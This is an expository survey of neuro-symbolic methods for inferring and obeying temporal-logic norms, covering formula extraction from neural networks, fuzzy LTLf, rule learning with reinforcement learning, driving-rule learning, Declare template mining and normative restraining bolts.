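Search programs are slow to find long formulas and need someone to supply the propositions, while networks with memory produce no rule that a supervisor can read. Some researchers therefore keep the norm as an explicit rule and use networks for the work that search does badly. A network can learn the formula, recognise the propositions in raw images, learn how to act under the rule, or propose rules for another program to test. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. One example is ILCL, which combines a formula search with a neural policy.

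Not all of these systems infer norms. The ones that recognise propositions usually start from a rule that a person has already written.

### Learning the formula by training

A network starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts all of them together to classify more traces correctly, rather than trying formulas one after another. If the network's structure follows that of LTLf, a program can translate the trained weights into a formula.

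Neider and Roy describe two learners of this kind, by Luo and colleagues (2022) and Wan and colleagues (2024). Both use graph neural networks, which store a vector of numbers at each node of a graph and repeatedly update it from the vectors of neighbouring nodes, a process called message passing. They represent each trace as a chain with one node per step, and the vector at each node encodes which parts of the unknown formula hold from that step onwards.

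The until operator suits message passing because its truth at one step depends only on that step and the next. The formula ¬*leave* U *close* holds at a step if the walker closes the gate then, or if the walker is not leaving and the formula holds at the next step. Messages travel back one step per round, so on walker A's trace the values change as follows.

| Round | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
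|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row matches the row of bits that the symbolic programs compute for the same formula. A single artificial neuron can perform this update, if it raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1:

new value = 2 × *close* + 1 × ¬*leave* + 1 × (value at the next step) − 1

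The result is 1 if *close* is true or both other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A program that finds the weights 2, 1, 1 and −1 can therefore translate them into "until".

Training may stop at weights that do not match any operator exactly, such as 2, 0.9, 0.6 and −0.75. If values of at least 0.5 count as true, a walker who is one step away from closing the gate scores 0.75, and the score falls to 0.6 at two steps, 0.51 at three and 0.46 at four. Until is still the closest operator, but the network rejects anyone who needs four steps or more. The network agrees with the formula on short visits, but on long ones the formula is right and the network is wrong. An extracted rule can thus be a better statement of the norm than the network it came from, but a supervisor who reads it will not know how the network behaves.

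According to Neider and Roy, the formula that Luo and colleagues extract from their network only approximates it. Wan and colleagues make the extraction reliable by restricting the weights to encode the meaning of the LTL operators. Neider and Roy still list no theoretical guarantee for either method, partly because training does not always find weights that fit every trace. A formula can therefore match its network perfectly and still misclassify some traces.

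This is a modest problem for clean data. Checking an extracted formula against the traces is quick, and if the formula fails, the learner can train again from different starting weights. But repeated failure would not prove that no formula fits, and a formula that passes the check may not be the smallest. A SAT-based search can settle both questions if it has enough time.

Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, use a recurrent network instead of a graph network. They design its recurrent part so that it can compute the temporal operators of LTLf. After training, they round the network's internal values to true or false, list its output for every combination in a truth table, and convert the table into a formula. They report that, in tests on randomly generated formulas, the method handled larger formulas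 than existing approaches and remained accurate with noisy data.

That comparison predates Bolt, so it does not show that a network is now the better choice for clean traces. A truth table also doubles in length with each added input, reaching 1,024 rows for ten inputs, and a formula that reproduces a long table faithfully may be too long to read. The main advantage of training a network is that the computation required does not grow with the number of possible formulas. Like the search it replaces, training still needs labelled traces and a list of propositions.

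### Weighted formulas and decision trees

Many norms concern measurements, such as speed or distance, and turning these into yes-or-no facts discards how close the behaviour came to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic keeps that information. Its propositions compare a measurement with a threshold, and each formula has a robustness score. *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza, 2026) describes this score as the size of a violation or the remaining safety margin. Because the score changes gradually, a network can learn from it.

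In the weighted version of this logic, each part of a formula also has a weight that expresses its importance. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, train a network to find such formulas. To join conditions with "and", the network averages their robustness scores rᵢ in a way that gives low scores more influence:

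r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of a condition and σ is a constant. Suppose a farm robot must keep away from sheep and stay below a speed limit, with both conditions weighted equally. It is well clear of the sheep (0.8) but slightly too fast (−0.2). With σ = 0.1, the combined score is −0.20, a violation. With σ = 1, the score is 0.07, so the network would classify the speeding robot as compliant. The written formula is "keep away and stay below the limit" in both cases, so a supervisor would have to know σ to predict the classification.

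Yuasa and colleagues find that the formulas earlier networks of this type produce contain unnecessary conditions, differ from one training run to the next, and are often too loose to be informative about the behaviour. Their network, TLNet, discards unpromising conditions before training, penalises complexity during training, and then repeatedly removes weights. In three simulated robot environments, its formulas were generally shorter, stricter and more consistent between runs than those of other methods, with no loss of accuracy.

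Consistency between runs makes an explanation more credible, but every run may produce the same wrong formula. TLNet's logic has "always" and "eventually" but no "until", so it cannot express the gate norm directly. TLNet is also designed to explain what a trained robot does, which reflects the norm only if the robot complies with it.

Yuasa and colleagues also mention decision trees as a way to find temporal formulas that separate two classes of trajectories. Each branching point tests a small formula, and the tests along the path to a classification combine into a rule. To explain an existing network with such a tree, a designer can train the tree on trajectories labelled with the network's classifications, then measure how often the tree agrees with the network on new trajectories. A larger tree can match the network more closely but is harder to read.

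### Recognising propositions in images

Every method that searches over traces needs raw observations to have already been turned into facts such as *open* and *close*. If the observations come from a camera at the gate, a person could label thousands of images to train a recogniser. Neuro-symbolic researchers try to avoid this labelling by using a formula they already have. They give the learner sequences of images, with one label per sequence stating whether it complied with the formula, and the learner must work out what each image shows. The formula stays fixed, and only the recognition of propositions is learned.

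The learner needs a version of LTLf that accepts uncertain facts. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, compare three fuzzy versions, in which a proposition can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not" always turns a into 1 − a. The versions differ in how they combine two values a and b:

- Gödel: "and" is the smaller value, "or" the larger.
- Product: "and" is ab, "or" is a + b − ab.
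- Łukasiewicz: "and" is a + b − 1 but at least 0, "or" is a + b but at most 1.

The temporal operators follow from these. "Eventually" joins the values at the present and all later steps with "or", and "always" joins them with "and". One of the paper's examples has three images and the rule G(*open* → F *close*) when applied to the gate. The recogniser supplies the first two rows.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
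|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *close* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| F *close*, Gödel | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *open* → F *close*, Gödel | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F *close*, Product | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| *open* → F *close*, Product | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The whole rule has a value of 0.70 in the Gödel version, which takes the smallest entry in its row, and 0.78 in the Product version, which multiplies the three entries. The Łukasiewicz version gives 1.

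Now suppose this visit is labelled as breaking the rule, so the recogniser must have made an error. In the Gödel version, the result of 0.70 comes entirely from *close* in image 3, and training corrects only that number, even if the error was in image 1. In the Product version, every image affects the result and receives some correction. In the Łukasiewicz version, small changes to any input leave the result at 1, so the recogniser learns nothing. Andreoni and colleagues cite a calculation that "always" over n steps gives a Łukasiewicz learner a usable signal for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which for ten steps is fewer than one in three million.

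They tested the versions on sequences of handwritten digits and of clothing pictures, with rules taken from common business-process patterns. All three did well with two kinds of image to tell apart. The results were very different with eight kinds and four patterns joined by "and".

| Version | Images recognised | Sequences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| Łukasiewicz | 37.6% | 87.7% |
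| Gödel | 19.9% | 86.2% |

The Gödel learner judged compliance correctly for 86% of the sequences but misclassified four out of five images. Its rule was correct and readable, but the words in the rule did not refer to what a reader would assume. High accuracy on compliance is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises the propositions correctly, particularly if most random sequences break at least one of four rules, since guessing "violation" would then usually be correct.

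The version that trains best is also less faithful to the logic, because only the Gödel version preserves all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. The lenient gate norm uses ¬*leave* W *close*, which in ordinary LTLf means the same as (¬*leave* U *close*) ∨ G ¬*leave*. Over two steps, with ¬*leave* at 0.5 throughout and *close* rising from 0 to 0.5, the Product version assigns 0.38 to the short form and 0.44 to the long form. The difference disappears once the recogniser is certain, since all the versions agree with ordinary LTLf when every value is 0 or 1.

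Earlier methods for the same task translate the formula into an automaton. Andreoni and colleagues evaluate the formula directly, working upwards through its syntax tree, and so avoid building an automaton that may be very large. The table shows how many seconds the logical part of each system took per pass through the training data.

| Test | Direct evaluation | Fuzzy automaton | Probabilistic automaton |
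|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four precedence-type patterns, up to 10 steps | 0.07 | 4.86 | 10.38 |
| Two response patterns, 200 steps | 0.008 | 3.69 | 5.89 |
| Four precedence patterns, 200 steps | 1.57 | 23.84 | 32.58 |

The direct method was about as accurate as the others on most tests, and more accurate on the longest sequences with eight kinds of image. Its running time barely changed with sequence length for the response patterns, which use only "always" and "eventually". It grew tenfold between 20 and 200 steps for the precedence patterns, because they contain "until", which the program evaluates one step at a time. These times leave out the image recogniser, so the saving in total training time is smaller. Four joined patterns are also few compared with the norms that apply on a road or in a hospital.

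### An automaton as a layer of a network

*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) keeps the automaton but writes it as tables of numbers. Each symbol has a table with the probability of moving from any state to any other. The network's state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of the automaton. At each step, the program computes where every symbol would lead and weights each result by the recogniser's confidence in that symbol.

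For the gate norm, the automaton starts in "nothing owed". If the recogniser gives the first image an 80% chance of showing *open* and a 20% chance of showing nothing relevant, the probability of "closing owed" becomes 0.8. If the second image has a 60% chance of showing *close* and a 40% chance of showing nothing relevant, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A walker who then leaves has complied with probability 0.68. If the visit is labelled as compliant, training lowers the recogniser's probability of *open* in the first image and raises its probability of *close* in the second. The label does not show which of the two estimates was wrong, and training needs many visits to determine this.

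Umili and colleagues tested this on surveillance videos in which two actors walk about and sometimes meet. They supplied a three-state automaton that defines "moving", "meeting" and "no event" by what each person is doing and whether the two are close together. After training on eight sequences, the system reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. An older system with the same automaton also scored 0.85, and the best network without one scored 0.78. There were only three test sequences, and the spread between runs was 0.11 to 0.20 for these systems, so the advantage over the plain network is suggestive at most. The score is also calculated frame by frame, a common practice in the field that Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues criticise because a system can label most frames correctly and still give an inconsistent account of the whole sequence.

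DeepDFA requires exactly one symbol at each step. If several propositions can be true together, each combination needs its own symbol, so the nine propositions in the video test would have required 512. The test needed only 32, because some combinations are impossible. A person cannot, for example, walk and run at the same time.

The same network can also support reinforcement learning. An agent in a grid world knows the automaton for its task but not what the items in the rule look like, so it learns to recognise them from its rewards while it learns to act. Umili and colleagues illustrate a limit of this approach with the task of visiting a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order. If the agent receives a reward only on completion, it learns that the last thing it saw was one of the three, but not which. More frequent rewards help it tell progress from failure, but it still cannot learn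 which item is which. All three have the same role in the rule, so swapping their names fits the rewards equally well.

All these tests fix the automaton in advance. In earlier work, Umili and Capobianco trained the tables instead, so that the system learns the rule as well. Lowering a "temperature" setting pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, which brings the trained network very close to an ordinary automaton that anyone can copy out. Such a learner could in principle find the norm that every fourth visitor must sweep the yard, which no LTL formula can express. But it would not have the fixed automaton that guides the recogniser in the published tests, and learning both the rule and the recogniser from compliance labels alone is harder than learning either one separately.

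### Rules for the norm and a network for the policy

Replacing the constraint network of ICRL with a rule learner gives a readable norm, while another network still learns the policy.

An early step in this direction was to represent the constraint with a network that can be read as a rule. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) first train a policy that ignores the constraints. A second network learns which states experts visit. States that the policy tends to visit but the second network rates as unlike the experts' serve as examples of probable violations. A third network learns to separate these from the experts' states. Its layers correspond to thresholds, "and" and "or", so its weights translate into a rule.

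On a simple navigation task, the rule's forbidden area overlapped the true one by 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. In Baert and colleagues' results, the rule kept its form as more demonstrations ignored the constraint, but its boundary moved a long way. One of its two thresholds was 6.2 when 10% of the demonstrations ignored the constraint, 4.4 at 20% and 13.8 at 30%. The method therefore seems less robust to demonstrators who break the rule than Baert and colleagues suggest.

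Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, use inductive logic programming for the rule and deep Q-learning for the policy. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the long-run value of each action. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The network learns the most rewarding policy under the current penalties.
2. The program looks for an action that this policy prefers but no expert ever takes in that situation.
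3. The rule learner generalises from this action to a rule, such as "do not drive off the road".
4. Every action that the rule covers receives a penalty, and the cycle starts again.

The generalisation in step 3 means the system needs much less experience. A constraint network has to learn about the verge place by place, whereas a single rule about leaving the road covers the whole verge, including on other maps. A person can also reject a rule or suggest an example while the system is learning.

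In a traffic simulator, Symplex learned to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on green. The researchers then added demonstrations from a larger map in which a pothole blocks the way. A strict ban on leaving the road would have made the destination unreachable. Symplex learned a new rule about the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road, so the car briefly left the road to drive around the pothole. The paper presents this as an illustration and reports no violation rates.

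The penalties make exceptions possible, but they do not create a strict order of priority. Suppose each step off the road carries a penalty of 5 and entering the pothole carries a penalty of 20. The car will take a two-step detour, which totals 10, but it will drive into the pothole to avoid a five-step detour, which totals 25. The ranking also depends on the order in which the system learns the rules, since newer rules receive larger penalties. If it had learned to avoid the pothole first, "stay on the road" would have had the larger penalty.

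In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) develop the same combination of rule learner and Q-network with weighted constraints. They report that, in a simulated traffic domain, their method learned strict constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods and could also learn rules with exceptions.

The rules shown for Symplex contain no temporal operators. Each rule applies to a single action in a single state, and "later rules override earlier ones" refers to the order in which rules are learned, not the order of events in a trajectory. Such rules could not express the gate norm unless a designer supplied a predicate such as "has opened the gate and not closed it", much as the designer here did for being on the road and in front of a pothole. ILCL shows that the same division of labour can work with temporal formulas.

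Symplex needs no extraction because its penalties come directly from the rules. A supervisor can see exactly what the system penalises, but can be less certain what the car will do, because the policy balances penalties against rewards and may estimate either badly.

### Language models as a source of candidate rules

Exhaustive search spends most of its time on formulas that no person would consider a norm. A language model trained on human writing can suggest plausible norms immediately. Neider and Roy describe models that translate written requirements into LTL, but there somebody has already stated the rule. To infer a rule from behaviour, a system must test the model's suggestions against what people did.

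*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) combines such suggestions with a planner. A person demonstrates a task to a robot one to three times. A vision-language model then writes several short Python programs that might describe what the person was trying to do. Each program examines the objects in a scene and produces a specification in a small part of LTL. The specification can require reaching a goal, reaching several goals in order, or maintaining a condition throughout. The planner then scores how well each program explains the demonstrations.

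The score follows Bayes' rule, with E for a program and τₖ for the k-th demonstration, which starts in scene xₖ:

P(E | demonstrations) ∝ P(E) × Πₖ P(τₖ | xₖ, E)

A robot arm can carry out each plan in infinitely many ways, so the system can't compute these probabilities exactly and estimates them from sampled movements. A program scores well if the demonstrated plan was sensible compared with other plans that would have met the same specification. A detour counts as evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better, as with the walkers who avoid the hayfield.

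Programs also score well for being specific. Suppose only one in 20 good ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright throughout. The mug is then about 20 times as likely to stay upright if the person meant to keep it upright as if they did not care. Three such demonstrations raise the factor to about 8,000. The comparison with someone who does not care serves the same purpose as the comparison with random behaviour in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method.

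The scores and notes on which requirements failed go back to the vision-language model, which revises its programs. After several rounds, the robot uses the best program to plan in new scenes.

In a simulated world of coloured blocks, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations of spatial tasks, compared with 22% for the same model without the planner's scores. On tasks with conditions or counting, the rates were 24% with the scores and 14% without them. On four long tasks with a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three. Its success rate in new scenes, judged from the planned behaviour, was 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the rate after three demonstrations was 10%, and the model never found a correct program.

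Most of the benefit therefore came from testing the model's suggestions rather than from the suggestions alone. The number of candidates fell from thousands or millions to a pool small enough to score, but each candidate took a lot of computation because the planner has to sample many movements. The system also depends on a planner that can already work out how to pick up and move objects, and on a vocabulary of relations such as "in" and "on".

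These programs describe tasks more naturally than norms. A program can choose different goals depending on which objects it finds at the start, but its specification cannot express a duty created by an event during the task. For example, a program could instruct a robot to open a gate and then close it, but could not require a robot on another errand to close the gate if it happens to open it.

Scoring can select a correct rule only if the model suggests it. The model is more likely to do so for household tasks than for NormGym's arbitrary norms, since people often write about tidying and sorting. NormGym also does not ensure that the hypothesis a model reports is the one that guides its actions. Zandonati and colleagues avoid this problem because their robot's planner executes the same program that a supervisor can read.

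## Norm learning in large applications

Most of the experiments described so far used grid worlds, simulated robots or artificial traces. Researchers have also learned temporal rules from city driving and from the records of large organisations, but only by restricting the rules to a few fixed forms. Others write the norms by hand instead of inferring them, and study how an agent can obey them in a larger environment.

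### Scoring plans for a car

In many self-driving systems, one program proposes several plans for the next few seconds, and another scores them and picks the best. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns the scoring rules from people's driving. It uses more than 100 hours of recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas, taken from the public NuPlan collection. The ICRL driving benchmark, by contrast, used artificial demonstrators.

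The rules combine 83 predicates. Of these, 63 describe the situation, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and 20 describe the plan, such as whether the car stops. Each predicate returns a number from −1 (false) to 1 (true). A language model helped write the predicates, and the researchers checked them by hand. Training adjusts the thresholds that some predicates contain, such as the highest comfortable acceleration.

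FLoRA builds its formula in layers:

- The temporal layers apply "always", "eventually" or neither to each predicate. There are two of them, so operators can nest.
- The propositional layer takes every pair of results, negates either one if necessary, and joins them with "and" or "or". With 83 predicates there are 3,403 pairs.
- The aggregation layer joins all the pairs into a single formula, again with "and" or "or".

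During training, the network mixes the operators instead of choosing one. As in the Gödel version of LTLf, "and" gives the smaller of two values and "or" gives the larger. For the values 0.6 and −0.4, a mixture of 55% "and" and 45% "or" therefore gives 0.05. To write down the rule, the program keeps only the operator with the largest weight. In this example that is "and", which gives −0.4, so the written rule rejects a plan that the network narrowly accepts. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The same mismatch can affect formulas extracted from graph neural networks.

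The program then simplifies the formula into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the plan must do this". It found 124 in all, and three of them appeared in almost every run:

- The car always stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to a possible collision stays safe, the ride must stay comfortable. Hard braking therefore remains acceptable in an emergency.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it must overtake at some point in the plan.

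The recordings contain only good driving, so a trivial rule, one that is always true, such as "the distance is safe or it is not", would give them all high scores. FLoRA therefore makes its rules slightly stricter after every batch of recordings. It moves each threshold slightly to lower the scores and adds weight to "and" in the aggregation layer. If a rule becomes too strict for the recordings, training on them loosens it again. In tests on one type of scenario, every learned rule was trivial when the researchers switched off either adjustment, but no learned rule was trivial with the settings they chose.

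This is a gradual version of looking for the strictest formula that fits the demonstrations, and it can likewise turn habits into rules. In scenarios where people rarely overtook, too few recordings supported the exception to the speeding rule, so the rule sometimes became just "keep to the speed limit".

### How well the driving rules worked

Xiong and colleagues tested FLoRA in simulation, with 15 candidate plans at each decision. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. In each table cell, the first number is for traffic that repeats its recorded movements and the second is for traffic that reacts to the car.

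| Source of the plans | Expert rules | Neural scorer | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 0.90; 0.91 | 0.79; 0.81 | 0.92; 0.93 |
| AT-Sampler, another rule-based planner | 0.83; 0.84 | 0.81; 0.80 | 0.89; 0.90 |
| ML-Prop, a neural planner | 0.81; 0.82 | 0.75; 0.76 | 0.86; 0.85 |

With plans from PDM, FLoRA beat the neural scorer in all nine types of scenario. With these plans, it had only a small lead over the expert rules, which were written for PDM. The expert rules beat FLoRA at following another car in recorded traffic (0.94 against 0.91) and near pedestrians and cyclists in reacting traffic (0.89 against 0.87). The number of plans mattered more than the choice between expert and learned rules. Raising it from 3 to 15 increased FLoRA's score in recorded traffic from 0.81 to 0.92.

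A high score shows that the rules select good plans, but not that human drivers treat the rules as norms. The researchers also assumed that the scorer had every other vehicle's future positions for the next four seconds, information that no car on a real road has.

The main sacrifice is expressiveness. Each temporal operator applies to a single predicate, so a rule cannot specify the order of two events. FLoRA's closest approximation to the gate norm would be F *open* → F *close*, which would accept a walker who closes the gate, opens it again and leaves. Nesting two operators adds little, because on a finite record "eventually always" and "always eventually" both mean only that the predicate is true at the last step.

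Xiong and colleagues leave out "until", arguing that other operators can replace it. For the gate norm, their replacement for ¬*leave* U *close* would be F *close* ∧ G(¬*leave* ∨ *close*). This is too strict because it forbids leaving at any step except one at which the walker also closes the gate, so it would reject walker A, who closed the gate and left afterwards. Losing "until" may matter little for a four-second plan, but if a duty arose a minute earlier, a designer would have to build it into a predicate.

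### Filling in templates from event logs

Banks, hospitals and other organisations keep event logs, which list the activities in each case in order. A case might be one loan application or one patient's treatment. Declare is a language of rule templates for such logs, and most of its templates have blanks for two activities, *a* and *b*:

| Template | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Response | Every *a* is later followed by *b*: G(*a* → F *b*) |
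| Precedence | *b* occurs only after *a* |
| Alternate response | Every *a* is followed by *b* before the next *a* |
| Chain response | Every *a* is immediately followed by *b* |
| Not co-existence | *a* and *b* never occur in the same case |

A Declare miner does not have to search for a formula's structure. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) describes the basic procedure, in which the user chooses some templates and the program fills the blanks with every combination of activities and checks the results against the log. With 50 activities, a template with two blanks has 50 × 49 = 2,450 candidates. The response rule has five symbols, and a general search over 50 propositions, in the language used earlier to count formulas, would have about three million candidates of that size.

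Checking a candidate is also easy. To test whether every opening of a gate is later followed by a closing, a program needs to find only the last closing in each case, because only openings after it break the rule. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) reports that mining time grows in proportion to the number of cases and candidates, but with the square of a case's length. A log of sepsis treatment gave 3,424 candidates across all templates. Some miners shorten the list of candidates before checking it. *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty (Technical Report)* (2019) describes a method that fills the templates' blanks only with activities that often occur together.

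Mining programs can also accept a rule that is sometimes violated. If walkers later close the gate after 184 of 200 openings, the response rule has 92% support and passes a 90% threshold. However, programs differ in what they count. *Mining Local Process Models* (2016) points out that Declare Miner counts the cases in which a rule holds throughout. This is less useful when an employee repeats an activity many times a day, since one lapse makes the whole day a violation.

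### Millions of events

Template mining has handled far larger records than any other method of learning temporal rules described here. Mavroudopoulos, Varvoutas and colleagues extracted all the Declare rules from three real logs of 1.2 to 2.5 million events in less than three minutes on an ordinary computer (*Exploiting general purpose big-data frameworks in process mining*).

*Declarative process mining in big data scenarios using an application-agnostic framework* (Mavroudopoulos, Balaktsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that updates its counts as new events arrive. The size of these counts does not depend on the number of events. The researchers enlarged two public logs, one from 1.2 million events to 96 million and the other from 150,000 to 30 million. The first log has 26 activities. The second has 624, which gives 388,752 ordered pairs of activities for each two-activity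 template.

Once the program had processed the larger log, it could list the rules for any support threshold in less than 20 seconds. Processing the events took much longer. For a single run on a medium-sized log, the new program was slower than competing tools. Two older tools, Declare Miner and MINERful, could not finish the largest tests.

The enlarged logs were mostly copies of the original cases with new case numbers. They are a fair test of how many events the program can handle, but they contain little new behaviour.

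### What templates miss

A frequent pattern is not necessarily a norm. Everyone who opens the farm gate later leaves the farm, so "every opening is followed by a departure" has a support of 100%, but it is not a duty. Template mining does not rule out such patterns by comparing observed behaviour with random behaviour, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's method does. Template miners also return overlapping rules, because a chain response always implies a plain response. Iacometta and Di Ciccio report in *Declarative Process Mining with MINERful, Reloaded* that MINERful can simplify the rules it finds.

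One way to separate norms from habits is to take the rules from documents instead of behaviour. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) extracts rules from models of how a process ought to run, then looks for violations in event logs.

The basic templates also do not represent who performs an activity or how long it takes. An extension called MP-Declare can express the rule that only a manager may decide on an application. The method of Mavroudopoulos and colleagues does not support such conditions, or deadlines measured in days. They offer a separate analysis that compares the average time between two activities in different groups of cases, such as approved and rejected insurance claims.

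Norms that involve three activities are a more basic difficulty. The response template is enough for the gate norm if each case is one visit that ends when the walker leaves, but not if a case covers several visits and walkers do other things between the relevant events. For example, a walker might open the gate, leave, come back, close it and leave again. Any two activities in this record occur in an order that also appears in some lawful record, so any combination of the templates that rejects it also rejects lawful records. *Mining Local Process Models* looks for patterns among more than two activities, but the number of candidates then grows much faster, and 50 activities give 117,600 ordered triples.

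*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews several projects that applied norm inference to other real records. Murali and colleagues adapted a Bayesian method to sequences of events between pairs of countries from the GDELT database. A model that included norms explained the events better than one with probabilities alone. Avery and colleagues extracted norms from what people wrote to one another in bug reports for open-source software, rather than from a record of actions. Their tool found 74% of the norms, and 73% of what it classified as norms was correct.

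### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Even after someone has stated a norm, an agent has to learn to obey it. A restraining bolt pairs an LTLf formula with a reward, which the agent receives on top of its ordinary reward whenever its behaviour satisfies the formula.

Rewarding an agent for satisfying a conditional norm can teach it the wrong behaviour, as Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains. The rule "if pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby vehicles must stop" is also true when there are no pedestrians. A car rewarded for satisfying it can therefore collect rewards on empty streets, and may learn to prolong its journey instead of reaching its destination. In some settings, the agent either delays like this or ignores the norm, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

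Normative restraining bolts punish violations instead. The designer writes a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. For the gate norm, it is

F(*open* ∧ (¬*close* U *leave*))

or "at some point the walker opens the gate, and then does not close it before leaving". An automaton follows the agent's behaviour, and when it detects a violation, the agent loses a fixed number of points. The automaton then returns to its starting state so that it can detect the next violation. An agent that never opens the gate gains nothing and loses nothing.

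This design can also handle duties that arise from a violation, such as slowing down if the car behind is too close. Each norm has its own penalty, but the designer has to find the right size for it by trial and error, which is hard when norms conflict.

The 2025 ordered version calculates the penalties from a ranking of the norms. If the agent learns optimal behaviour, it will break the norms as little as possible, giving priority to those ranked highest. In one test, an agent had to reach a market by a deadline and avoid dangerous areas. The deadline ranked higher and there was no other way to reach the market, so the agent crossed a dangerous area once. It did not cross a second time, although doing so would have let it collect more resources.

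The calculation confined this version to small environments because it had to find every policy that would be optimal under some combination of penalties. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, estimate its complexity at roughly |A| to the power |S′|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S′| the number of states in the product MDP. They note that the 2025 method needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find the penalties for two norms in a fairly small environment. The learner also stored a value for every action in every state of the product MDP.

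### Restraining bolts with deep networks

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues replace the table of values with a neural network, which receives a description of the environment and the current state of each automaton. Each automaton adds one input per state, so ten two-state automata add only 20 inputs. They tried deep Q-networks (DQN), which Symplex also uses, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy directly in small steps.

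They also replaced the exact calculation of penalties with a search. For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of penalties, trained five agents with each, and scored how they behaved. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search that trains every agent for that long takes about 2,500 core-hours per set of norms. The result no longer has the guarantee of the ordered version.

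The researchers deliberately gave up the strict ranking. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the best policy for a self-driving car is never to drive, because every journey carries some risk. In their scoring, each step up in rank multiplies a norm's importance by ten. The program will therefore allow a norm's violation rate to rise by one percentage point if this cuts the rate for the norm one rank below by more than ten points.

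The test environment was a version of Pac-Man with a maze of 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets and two ghosts. One norm forbade eating ghosts. Another obliged the agent to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Because the two conflicted, the researchers ranked the obligation higher.

| Norms in force | Measure | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ghosts eaten per game | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Eat no ghosts | Ghosts eaten per game | 0.009 | 0.005 |
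| Eat a ghost before 100 points | Games in which the agent missed the deadline | 12% | 6% |
| Both | Games in which the agent missed the deadline | 41% | 4% |
| Both | Ghosts eaten per game | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| Both | Games won | 18% | 82% |

The best response to the conflict is to eat one ghost in time and no more. PPO came close to this, while DQN often ate none and lost most of its games. Obeying the ban on eating ghosts also lowered DQN's average score from 1,490 to 869, because ghosts are worth many points.

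Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game instead of 83 prepared features. The agent learned to eat no ghosts, and when trained on the deadline norm alone, it broke that norm in 14% of games. But training failed for every set of norms that contained the conflict. They say the agent has difficulty connecting the penalty for missing the deadline with its earlier decision to pass up a chance to eat a ghost, because the penalty comes long afterwards. The automata show that a duty is pending, but the agent still has to learn how to respond.

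Even with images, the automata received labels from a separate function indicating when the agent had eaten a ghost and which colour it was. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to recognise such events itself, and that mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. They wrote all the norms by hand. For comparison, they cite a study by Noothigattu and colleagues that used IRL and averaged 0.03 violations of the ban per game, but in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid.

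### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, combines reinforcement learning with a debate about whether a norm applies. Stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police supply arguments for and against applying each norm. For example, the law forbids stopping on the road. The company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception, and the police reply that there is a parking space nearby, which cancels the exception. If the norm still applies after the debate and the taxi has stopped, the taxi receives a violation signal.

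The agent learns one value for expected reward and another for expected violations. It first discards every action that would lead to more violations than necessary, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. Another version allows a set amount of violation in order to gain more reward.

Alcaraz leaves the designer to supply the norms, using an existing norm inference method, and provides an algorithm called ARIA that learns only the exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour. The thesis tests ARIA on standard classification data, and separately tests the taxi in a simulation with hand-written norms and arguments. It does not test the whole process, from recorded behaviour to an agent that follows the norms.

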